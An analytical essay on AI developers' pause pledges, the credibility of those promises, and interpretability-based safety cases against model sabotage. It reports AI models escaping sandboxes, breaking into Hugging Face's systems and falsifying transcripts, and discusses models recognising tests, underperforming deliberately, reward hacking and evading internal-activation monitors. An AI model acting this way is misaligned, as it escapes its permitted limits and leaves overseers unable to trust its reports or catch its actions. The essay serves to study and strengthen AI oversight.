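The second version of Google DeepMind's policy named an automated monitor as a safeguard for a model that might undermine human control. But none of the three companies with the earliest policies specified a safeguard for a model able to evade such a monitor. Anthropic offered a sketch, OpenAI stated a required result, and Google DeepMind included a note about future work. Later policies are not obviously better, since the current pause pledges of Microsoft and OpenAI also do not specify what safeguard would end the pause.

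### OpenAI's promise to do the research

A company can respond more directly to a missing safeguard by promising the research that would produce it. OpenAI had done this in July 2023, before any of these policies existed. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

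The company acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to control such a system and that the team might fail. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and have many copies of it do most of the work. To check that this researcher could be trusted, the team intended to automate the search for bad behaviour and, through interpretability, for problems in a model's internal workings. It would then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Interpretability had much the same role in Anthropic's example two months later.

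The team lasted ten months and published some research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments that same week.

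OpenAI could not guarantee the scientific half of this promise, so a failure to solve alignment by July 2027 would not by itself show bad faith. It could deliver the promised computing power without any new discovery, because it already had that computing power and could measure it. The amount was smaller than it sounded, since it was a share of what the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the team's full allotment would be 2 percent of it. OpenAI also never published how it would count the 20 percent or over what period it would deliver it, so outsiders had to rely on former employees and the press to learn whether the team had received it.

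## The dispute over whether such promises would be kept

A promise to stop work for an unknown time commits a company to much more than a promise of computing power does. In the autumn of 2023, soon after Anthropic published its policy, people worried about AI began to argue over whether any developer would keep such a promise. They agreed on a good deal. Several supporters of the company policies said they would have preferred a worldwide pause, and most of the argument was about what to ask of companies in the meantime.

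### The case for conditional pauses

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that people who want a pause presumably have some idea of what should end it. They should ask companies to write that condition into their policies, he said, because a company or a government can act on a concrete demand. He thought a permanent stop was not yet realistic.

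Hubinger knew that nobody could yet state the condition for the most dangerous models. Developers could test fairly reliably whether a model was able to do something if it tried, but not when it would try. He therefore wanted each policy to contain "an explicitly empty hole" for models that might be able to seize control. Researchers would fill it once they could check a model's safety by understanding its internal workings, which is the aim of interpretability research. Governments would turn the policies into law. If interpretability had succeeded by the time such models arrived, developers would pass the check and continue. Otherwise, the law would block them, and they would have to move resources from building larger models into interpretability. A company bound only by its own policy could change the policy instead.

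Karnofsky was more pessimistic in *We're not ready* (2023). (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) He put the chance that AI would transform the world within a few years at more than 10 percent, and thought nobody could have adequate protection ready in that case. He thought alignment needed breakthroughs whose timing he could not predict, so even decades might not be enough. He would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause.

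But Karnofsky feared that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. A government might ban large training runs, for example, while companies kept improving their algorithms and buying chips, so that progress sped up sharply when the ban ended. Conditional pauses could win over people who thought the danger was remote or manageable. He thought the most valuable step was to get wide agreement that a pause might be needed at all, since people could revise the conditions later.

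Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind these policies, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good policies, carried out well, might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold. He reasoned that strong signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a disaster, and that developers would then either manage the risk or stop. His main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. He also conceded that a tenfold cut might still leave private companies imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably object to calling this "responsible".

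None of these supporters thought voluntary promises would be enough. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky warned against expecting them to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". He sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment for a year or two, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and governments could start to regulate perhaps two years after he wrote. METR hoped that regulators would learn from the companies' experience and hire some of the people who had run the policies. Christiano would have had serious reservations about the approach if he had thought it made regulation harder. Their case therefore depended on governments taking over before the promises were seriously tested.

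### Unmeasured risks and editable promises

Simeon Campos (simeon_c, 2023), who worked on AI standards, criticised the policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. In ordinary risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept and then shows that its project stays below that level. American regulators, for instance, require a reactor design to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic had written only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, which Campos pointed out could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

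He made a similar complaint about one of METR's example thresholds, a model that lets most people with a life sciences degree match a specialist at developing biological weapons. He objected that nobody had explained why "most" was the right proportion, or whether 10 percent would have been acceptable. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, also called for risk thresholds that outsiders could verify.

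This problem is worst where the safeguard is missing. If a company has never said how much risk it will accept, nobody can say what evidence about a model's goals would justify ending a pause.

Campos responded to the obvious objection, that any number would be a guess, by arguing that nuclear engineers began estimating the odds of rare accidents in the 1970s with little data and improved with practice. Collman, Rogero and Brewer made the same demand in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), after reviewing five company frameworks. They wrote as individuals in a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. They found that no company had a process for estimating the total risk it was creating. They expected critics to dispute any figure a company gave, and considered that dispute much of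 the reason to give one.

Outsiders can do more with a disputed number than with the word "unlikely", but a number still might not settle much. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about the yearly risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system, some answers were well above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but that would also be the likely outcome if the risk were 1 percent a year.

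Hubinger replied to Campos that he also found the existing policies insufficient. He thought they disagreed about whether adopting such policies would make better regulation easier or harder. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating new chances to legislate. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and feared that governments would adopt a weak version because it seemed to offer safety without slowing progress. The day after Campos published, METR revised its page to stress that company policies do not replace regulation, because readers had worried that people would think they did.

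Campos also doubted that companies would strengthen their first drafts fast enough. He asked for an example of any industry that had done this within five years, and said aviation had needed decades and many crashes. In the 1970s, carmakers did put catalytic converters on the road within five years, but they were working under a law. Hubinger had imagined governments stepping in to deal with a reckless minority once most companies had good policies. By early 2025, even Anthropic had not yet written its requirements for ASL-4, and one commenter on Hubinger's post thought his plan looked worse than it had in 2023.

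Other critics doubted that a company could bind itself with a document it was free to edit. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, discussed this with another researcher in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). Habryka said that a company can write down what it expects to do or try to bind itself, and that the policies mixed the two. If people treat a policy as binding, the company has a reason to promise very little, which he thought was why Anthropic had only promised to make its most important decisions later.

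The other researcher also called the policy an IOU, but found that more or less acceptable. The researcher reasoned that even an editable policy makes it harder for a company to become less safe, and gives employees something to cite when they object or blow the whistle. The researcher thought a good safety case based on interpretability was quite unlikely within five years, so requiring one would come close to banning the models concerned.

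Both estimated about a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would add ASL-4 tests and fairly specific safeguards within two years, provided no model reached ASL-3 first. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards after about a year and a half, so the forecast as stated was never tested.

Habryka most feared the other 40 percent, in which the policy would have quieted Anthropic's critics and then come to nothing. The other researcher suggested that critics withhold full approval until Anthropic delivered. Habryka doubted this would work for long, because AI companies already employed most of the people working on AI safety and critics would have less and less influence. Both liked the idea of employees writing down in advance what would make them quit publicly. Christiano wanted independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy, though he thought requiring publication and board approval was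 much better than nothing.

### What makes a promise credible

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make their promises and threats believable by giving up the freedom to back out. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying even slightly more would now lose him money, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can see this and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because someone else will collect the money and nobody can dispute what the price was.

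Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why even a sincere promise may not be kept. A plan is time-inconsistent if the person who made it will later want to abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. For example, suppose a government announces that it will not build flood defences for houses on a flood plain, because it wants nobody to build there. Once the houses exist, protecting them becomes the better choice. Builders can foresee this, so they build the houses despite the announcement.

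A pause pledge has the same weakness. The developer gains trust and goodwill when it makes the promise, but doesn't have to give up profits until years later. Hubinger considered this an advantage, because companies are much more willing to give up possible future profits than present ones, and so are readier to sign. But it is also a reason to doubt that they would keep the pledge, because by the time it applies, those profits are present ones.

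Let *D* be what the delay would cost the developer, *B* the cost of breaking the promise, and *H* the harm it would avoid by waiting, counting only harm that the developer cares about. A developer that weighs only these costs keeps its word if

*B* + *H* > *D*.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each month of delay costs the developer $0.5 billion. Breaking the promise would cost it $3 billion, as staff leave and customers and officials lose trust. Releasing the model without the safeguard carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that the developer would count as a $100 billion loss, so waiting is worth $1 billion. *B* and *H* add up to $4 billion, so the developer will wait up to eight months.

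If the missing safeguard is a misuse filter that needs three more months, the delay costs $1.5 billion and the developer keeps its promise. If the missing safeguard is instead evidence about the model's goals, and researchers are equally likely to find it in three months or in sixty, the average wait is 31.5 months.

| What the developer does | Expected cost (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| Releases the model at once | $4 billion |
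| Waits three months, then releases it with or without the safeguard | $1.5 billion + half of $4 billion = $3.5 billion |
| Waits as long as the research takes | $15.75 billion |

The developer loses least by pausing for three months and then breaking its promise if the research has failed. So a developer can begin a pause in good faith and still be unlikely to finish it. After three months without a result, the developer also learns that it faces another 57 months of pausing.

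A developer has less reason to wait if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model, because its restraint may then prevent no harm. If *H* is zero, the developer will wait at most six months, or less if it is also losing customers to the competitor.

Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. If it would cost them $5 trillion, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of $50 billion. Delay costs the developer $500 million a month, so avoiding that loss would justify a delay of 100 months, but the developer would accept only eight. This gap is the main reason for wanting a law, which both Campos and the supporters of company policies did.

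A developer can narrow the gap a little on its own. Employees who have publicly said when they would resign make the promise harder to break. Money set aside for a pause makes the promise easier to keep, and if that money halved the monthly cost in the example, the developer would wait sixteen months. This makes Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause more important than it may have looked. Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had dropped this promise by March 2025, and that no other company they reviewed had made one like it.

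The example has so far assumed that everyone knows the model has reached the threshold. Suppose instead that the tests leave even odds, and that outsiders would catch a wrong denial one time in five. If the developer announces that the model is below the threshold, its expected cost is

0.5 × (0.2 × $3 billion + $1 billion) = $0.8 billion.

That is less than the cost of waiting three months for a filter. The longest delay the developer would accept has fallen from eight months to about seven weeks. This can happen without anyone lying, because the evidence supports either answer and only one of them stops the company's work.

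Real tests are ambiguous in this way. Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows the least a model can do, and that a capable model may deliberately underperform. They also added words they thought were missing from the companies' statements. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose", since the company can act only on its own assessment.

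Some developers leave a buffer to account for uncertainty in their tests. This helps prevent a dangerous mistake, but it also requires the developer to stop while its model is probably still safe, which makes the delay harder to defend to investors and staff.

People sometimes keep a promise because they made it, and this simple model leaves out that motive. One could count it as part of *B*, but nobody knows how strong the motive is until keeping the promise requires a sacrifice.

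### Escape clauses

METR's escape clause sets demanding conditions. A developer that uses it must admit that its own work is no longer safe, have strong reason to think that others are going ahead with comparably dangerous models, call the situation dire, and seek the US government's views.

Campos called this a "white knight clause", because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is better than its rivals. He argued that every company believes this about itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they had to stay in front to solve alignment, while Meta and the French developer Mistral would say they were preventing control of AI from being concentrated. He did not expect the duty to inform the authorities to deter anyone, since an attentive government would not have left the problem to a company. He concluded that the clause destroys the commitment, though he gave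 Anthropic credit for adopting only a weakened form of the clause.

Karnofsky defended the clause on the grounds that almost any attempt to reduce AI risks puts careful developers at a disadvantage unless everyone has to take part. He also hoped developers would not need the clause soon, because a few companies interested in such commitments seemed likely to build the next generation of leading models.

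By early 2025, developers were already asking what a company should do if dangerous models were already widely available and its own restraint would not make anyone safer. Painter reported many such questions, especially after the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He wanted to settle what a company would owe the public in that case, which might include demonstrating the danger to officials or explaining exactly why the risk had become so high.

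The effect of an escape clause depends on what a developer loses by using it. A rival's progress has already reduced the harm that the developer can prevent by waiting. If it can then invoke the clause without losing anything, it has no reason to accept any delay. METR's version requires the developer to admit that its work is unsafe. If that admission would cost it $2 billion in the invented example, it would still wait up to four months before making it. The government would also learn something from the admission that it would not learn from a quiet breach. Campos is right about a clause that a developer loses nothing by using, but METR's wording would preserve some of the promise if a company followed it.

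Karnofsky's looser clause applies only when the rival is not following the commitments, so two developers who both keep their commitments do not release each other from them. But each has to judge whether the other is keeping them, usually without being able to check, and a company that wants to continue development has a strong incentive to suspect that its rival is not.

Anthropic had refused to excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that rivals' models were just as dangerous, but it dropped that refusal in the second version of its policy. The new version said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Five companies could each say this truthfully and still together create a large risk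 that none would be accountable for. In 2026, people were still arguing about whether such wording meant that Anthropic had never promised to pause alone.

Campos proposed reversing the condition. A company would promise to adopt safeguards strong enough to make the risk acceptable, provided that all other large developers did the same, enforcement was reliable, and the government allowed them to cooperate despite competition law. Painter saw a similar use in Google's statement that it might follow its framework only if others did, since governments can learn from it which rules the company thinks everyone should follow.

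### Promises that nobody made

Developers can also set the wrong conditions, or fail to set any for a danger that later appears. A later proposal for "retroactive" if-then commitments tries to address this by having developers act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. According to the proposal, a sensible commitment in 2020 would have required a pause if AI systems showed apparent deception or pretended to share their trainers' aims. Models have since done such things. Nobody knows which safeguard would be the right response, so under the proposal developers should pause until safety researchers agree on one and companies have put it in place.

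The argument is a useful check on shifting standards. People get used to behaviour that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, and a developer can always find reasons why the latest example does not count. The argument is also right that not knowing which safeguard to use does not justify continuing without one.

Anyone who writes a commitment today and dates it 2020 already knows what models went on to do. They can choose the warning signs that have since appeared and leave out the ones that turned out to be harmless. Someone in 2020 might just as well have promised to pause when a machine could hold a convincing conversation or write working software. Imagined tests deserve no more trust than the ones developers actually wrote, which were partly guesswork.

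The condition for ending the pause is also weak. Safety researchers disagree about how dangerous current models are, so they may not agree on a remedy for many years. Some also think they need more capable models to make progress on alignment. If they are right, a pause would slow the research meant to end it. Karnofsky believed in 2023 that researchers could still learn a huge amount from the models they already had, which partly answers that objection.

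The proposal has no force as a commitment, because a company that never promised to follow it loses no credibility by ignoring it. It can still be a good argument for pausing, but it has to persuade people that the danger is real now.

The argument is stronger when applied to something a developer wrote at the time. Collman and colleagues point to Anthropic's policy, which gave an AI system trying to subvert its operators' goals as an example of a future risk. A couple of months after adopting that language, Anthropic published research showing this behaviour in one of its own models. The company had not said what it would do when the behaviour appeared.

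## What an interpretability-based argument for alignment would have to show, and how far research has come

Anthropic suggested in 2023 that its ASL-4 safeguards might include evidence from a model's internal workings. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), which Anthropic published in November 2024, outlines how a developer might justify using a model that could do catastrophic harm. One sketch bases the argument on interpretability, another on AI control, and the third on an analysis of training incentives. Grosse offered the sketches as hypothetical examples, not company policy, and in his view none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was also working on safety cases, did not expect any sketch written in 2024 to justify high confidence. It wanted the exercise to identify open problems, and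 Grosse's interpretability sketch does this well.

### The argument step by step

Grosse was concerned that a sufficiently capable model might sabotage the company using it, or the tests and monitors meant to keep it in check. Ordinary tests cannot rule this out, since the model could fail them on purpose.

The goal of the interpretability sketch is therefore to prove that the model cannot carry out sabotage without setting off a monitor on its internal activity, which would lead to a close analysis of the session. This claim is narrower than the claim that the model has no harmful goals, because it could also be true of a model that had such goals but could not act on them unnoticed.

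To build the monitor, researchers have to turn the model's internal activity into something people can read. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that a few individual neurons stand for a recognisable concept but most mix many together, which researchers call superposition. They can partly undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

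*x* = *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *e*

Each *d* is a pattern of activations called a feature, and each *a* measures how strongly that feature is active. Most of the *a*s are zero at any moment. The error *e* is the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reproduce. Researchers, or another AI system, then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. One feature that Anthropic found represented hedging or hesitating.

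The developer next has to find the features that would accompany sabotage. The sketch divides these into features of medium and high concern. Deception might be of medium concern, since a model can lie harmlessly when it plays a shady car salesman. Intent to carry out a harmful plan would be of high concern. The evidence would come from the features' descriptions and from which ones activate when researchers instruct the model to misbehave or alter its activations to make it misbehave.

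The developer then monitors these features during all use of the model, inside and outside the company. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, it withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one. This rule tolerates very few false alarms. Suppose people hold 10 million sessions with the model and the developer tolerates five alarms. A feature that activated by mistake once in a million sessions would cause about ten, and the developer would have to withdraw the model even if it were safe.

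The developer must also show that sabotage depends on the features it monitors. Researchers would test this by switching off a feature in a "model organism", a model they have trained to misbehave. If the misbehaviour stops, the feature was necessary for it in that model. But the developer's claim covers every way a model could commit sabotage, and another model might do so using a feature that nobody has listed, or a combination of features that each seem harmless.

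To further support the argument, researchers would turn features up or down to see whether the model acts differently when it believes it is in real use rather than in a test. They would also hold contests in which a red team trains a model to misbehave in one specific situation while escaping detection, and a blue team tries to catch it.

Grosse acknowledged that reliable features of high concern would be difficult to find, that features might not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones, and that model organisms might not resemble a model that goes wrong on its own. The argument also assumes that the model cannot alter its own activations to avoid the monitor. Grosse thought that a model could not learn to do this unless training gave it some signal to learn from. He added that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that he had no clear picture of how. A commenter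 on the Alignment Forum proposed testing the assumption by asking Claude for a San Francisco travel guide that activates its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, and checking whether larger models do better.

Finding the features is harder than it first appears because, as *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out, a dictionary generally contains only features that occur in the text used to build it. A feature of high concern almost never occurs in normal use, or the developer would already have withdrawn the model. Researchers therefore have to make it occur. They could look for it in a version of the model that has not yet had safety training, or record the model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write. They could also tell the model to behave badly, but developers want a model that refuses to take catastrophic actions even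 when instructed to.

All of these methods rely on the feature looking the same when the model misbehaves of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers might gather enough evidence to consider this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. The most realistic test subject would be the first model that actually schemed against its developer, and he called waiting for one "a risky game". A reply on behalf of the sketch agreed that finding these features was an open problem that might have no solution. It suggested looking for combinations, such as an active feature for harmful intent with no active feature attributing the thought to a fictional character.

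### Why finding nothing proves little

Interpretability can expose a problem much more easily than it can rule one out. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Researchers who catch a model planning to deceive its users know that something is wrong, even if they don't understand the rest of the model. If they find no such plan, they need a reason to think they would have found one before they can conclude that none exists.

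One obstacle is that researchers have examined only a small part of a model. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in the model. It had also traced a small number of circuits, which are groups of features that together carry out a step of reasoning, and expected there to be millions.

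Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is much more optimistic. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition, and that they can study most neurons directly without first building a dictionary. His preliminary audits of an open model, Qwen3-32B, separately counted the two directions in which a neuron can respond. He estimates that roughly 90 percent have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

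Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. If he is right, researchers can explore far more of a model than they believed in 2025. They would still have to work out what the neurons compute together, since knowing what each one responds to does not yet reveal a plan. A safety case would also need an argument about the remaining few percent.

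To measure how often a detector misses harmful goals, researchers also need models known to have such goals. The only ones they can be sure about are those they have trained to misbehave, and nobody knows how closely these resemble a model that acquired a harmful goal by accident during ordinary training and learned to hide it.

A sound result for one model may not hold for the next. A new model has its own activations, so researchers must build and check a new dictionary, and Amodei notes that larger models are more complicated. Many methods also assume that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Henry, who builds tools that depend on this assumption, accepts that people will need other methods if it stops being true for a superintelligent model.

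A worked example with invented numbers shows how far a clean result can go. Let *p* be the chance, before any examination, that a model has a harmful hidden goal. Let *m* be the detector's miss rate, meaning the share of harmful models that it wrongly passes, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. If the detector finds nothing, the remaining chance that the model is harmful is

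*pm* ÷ [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose *p* is 10 percent and *f* is 5 percent.

| Miss rate | Chance that the model is harmful after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.12% |

A detector that misses one harmful model in five still cuts the risk by more than three quarters. But to get the risk down to about one in a thousand, a developer would need a miss rate below 1 percent, and would need to know that the rate was that low. If a detector catches all 20 planted models in a test, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the miss rate is below about 14 percent. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the developer would need a test in which the detector caught about 300 planted models without a miss.

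All of those 300 would still be planted. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of flaws like the planted ones but 60 percent of flaws that arise in some other way, and that both kinds are equally likely. The true miss rate is then 30.5 percent, and a clean result leaves a 3.4 percent chance that the model is harmful, nearly thirty times the figure the developer would calculate from its own tests. Running the same detector again would not help much, because it would probably miss the same flaws.

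### Tests on models with planted flaws

Before April 2025, Anthropic ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind. A red team gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several blue teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

The auditing game showed that these tools can help people find a hidden objective that someone else planted. It was easier than a real audit in an important respect, because the blue teams knew there was something to find. They could keep looking until they found it, and the red team could tell them whether they were right. A company examining a new model has to decide when to stop looking, with nobody to confirm its answer. The successful teams also used other methods, so their success does not measure what interpretability would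 achieve alone.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audits would catch models trained to sabotage the company. The audits could catch them, but these models sabotaged overtly, and Grosse's safety case is mainly meant for models that would hide what they were doing.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) then tried to make the tools more expressive. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the original's information. A person can read the description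 without first building a dictionary and naming millions of features.

The researchers tested this on an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data. This matters for the safety case because a model that became misaligned by accident would have no planted training documents for investigators to find.

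But the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. It rewards any text that lets the second copy rebuild the numbers, and such a text could in principle mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on all three Claude models they studied, and they confirmed their main examples with other methods. An investigator can check a surprising finding the same way, but it is much harder to confirm that thousands of unremarkable descriptions have left nothing out.

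Researchers are still correcting their interpretability tools. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers by averaging, over many positions in a text, how small changes in the activations would affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

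### Internal evidence in audits and risk reports

In October 2025 Anthropic released a trial version of the affirmative case that its policy would require for later models. Anthropic called such cases "uncharted territory for the field". It had published sketches but had never prepared a complete one, and did not know of any from another leading developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the work took six months, involved hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4. The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* notes that the report used no interpretability.

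So Anthropic's first full argument for a real model, written eleven months after Grosse's sketch, did not use the evidence the company had once offered as its example. Anthropic could leave it out partly because it was assessing a present-day model and could rely on other evidence. Bowman also found that the usual division of the argument into ability, alignment and control did not work for current models, and that a real deployment brought constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Interpretability may therefore end up as one part of an argument that also uses other kinds of evidence, rather than as a standalone proof.

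Companies have since used internal evidence much more in their audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors read descriptions of the model's activations and found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The auditors would have missed these cases if they had read only the model's written answers, and such cases affect how far the results of every other test can be trusted.

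*White-Box Interpretability*, an online guide to these methods, reports that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the way through the model. The features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and the researchers estimated which of them influenced the model's behaviour. Grosse's monitor would need features of this kind. But the autoencoder covered only that layer, at one point in training, and nobody has shown that all harmful planning would involve these features.

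Detectors work best where developers have plenty of real examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model is reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. The company trained probes, small classifiers applied to the model's activations, to detect the signal with little compute while the model is running. Models cheat often enough that researchers can test the probes on real cases. Researchers have no comparable set of models that secretly pursue harmful goals over a long period.

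Some investigations still proceed without evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' own written reasoning. METR found that the agents had looked into ways of faking or deleting their transcripts, and had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of those it evaluated. METR had no access to the main model and could not question it. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports and found no mention of interpretability or activations in either.

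The most complete argument that Anthropic now makes is in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of its main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up across most situations and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four grounds for this:

- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experiments with training processes designed to produce misaligned models make it somewhat unlikely.
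- It considers it somewhat unlikely that the training it actually used produced such misalignment.
- Its alignment assessment of the models makes it unlikely.

None of these is a claim to understand how the models work inside. Findings like those from the Opus 4.6 audit belong in the alignment assessment as one of several kinds of evidence.

Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining grounds that, by its own ratings, individually support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". This is reasonable if the grounds would fail for different reasons. But if a model recognised tests and behaved well in them, the alignment assessment would be weaker evidence, and if earlier models had done the same, so would Anthropic's experience with them. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might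 change suddenly as they get larger. Better interpretability would help most with test recognition, because it can sometimes reveal a belief that the model does not state.

### How the research targets changed

In April 2025 Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem in even the most advanced models. He expected formal tests like this to be a key part of how Anthropic would assess ASL-4 models. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability getting that far within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On these dates, those dangerous systems could arrive three to nine years before the scan. He proposed limiting chip exports to China to gain time, and thought this might give democracies a lead of one or two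 years.

Anthropic also set a nearer-term goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is less than the safety case requires, because the tools could still miss a dangerous flaw. Amodei opposed making companies run such scans, partly because it was unclear what a law should require. Anyone trying to write the ASL-4 standard inside Anthropic faced the same difficulty.

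Amodei added that interpretability can check a model's alignment independently only if developers do not train the model to score well on it. If they did, the model might learn to produce reassuring activations while keeping the behaviour they wanted to remove. Even using the results to choose between versions of a model gradually weakens the check. Grosse's sketch includes a similar precaution. This condition makes the research harder because a developer that finds a problem through interpretability has to fix it without directly training the signal away, and each round of fixing makes the evidence slightly less trustworthy.

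During 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), published that December, explains that the team planned to choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and that suit its particular skills, and to measure its progress on testable tasks. The team found that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting in complex environments over long chains of reasoning, as the models that cause most concern do.

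In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested as one example that influenced him. Researchers can study that question without first understanding the whole model. Henry reports that Nanda does not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Nanda still thinks the work is worth funding because it adds to the safety of the systems built before superintelligence.

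Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in a similar way. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its live systems, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

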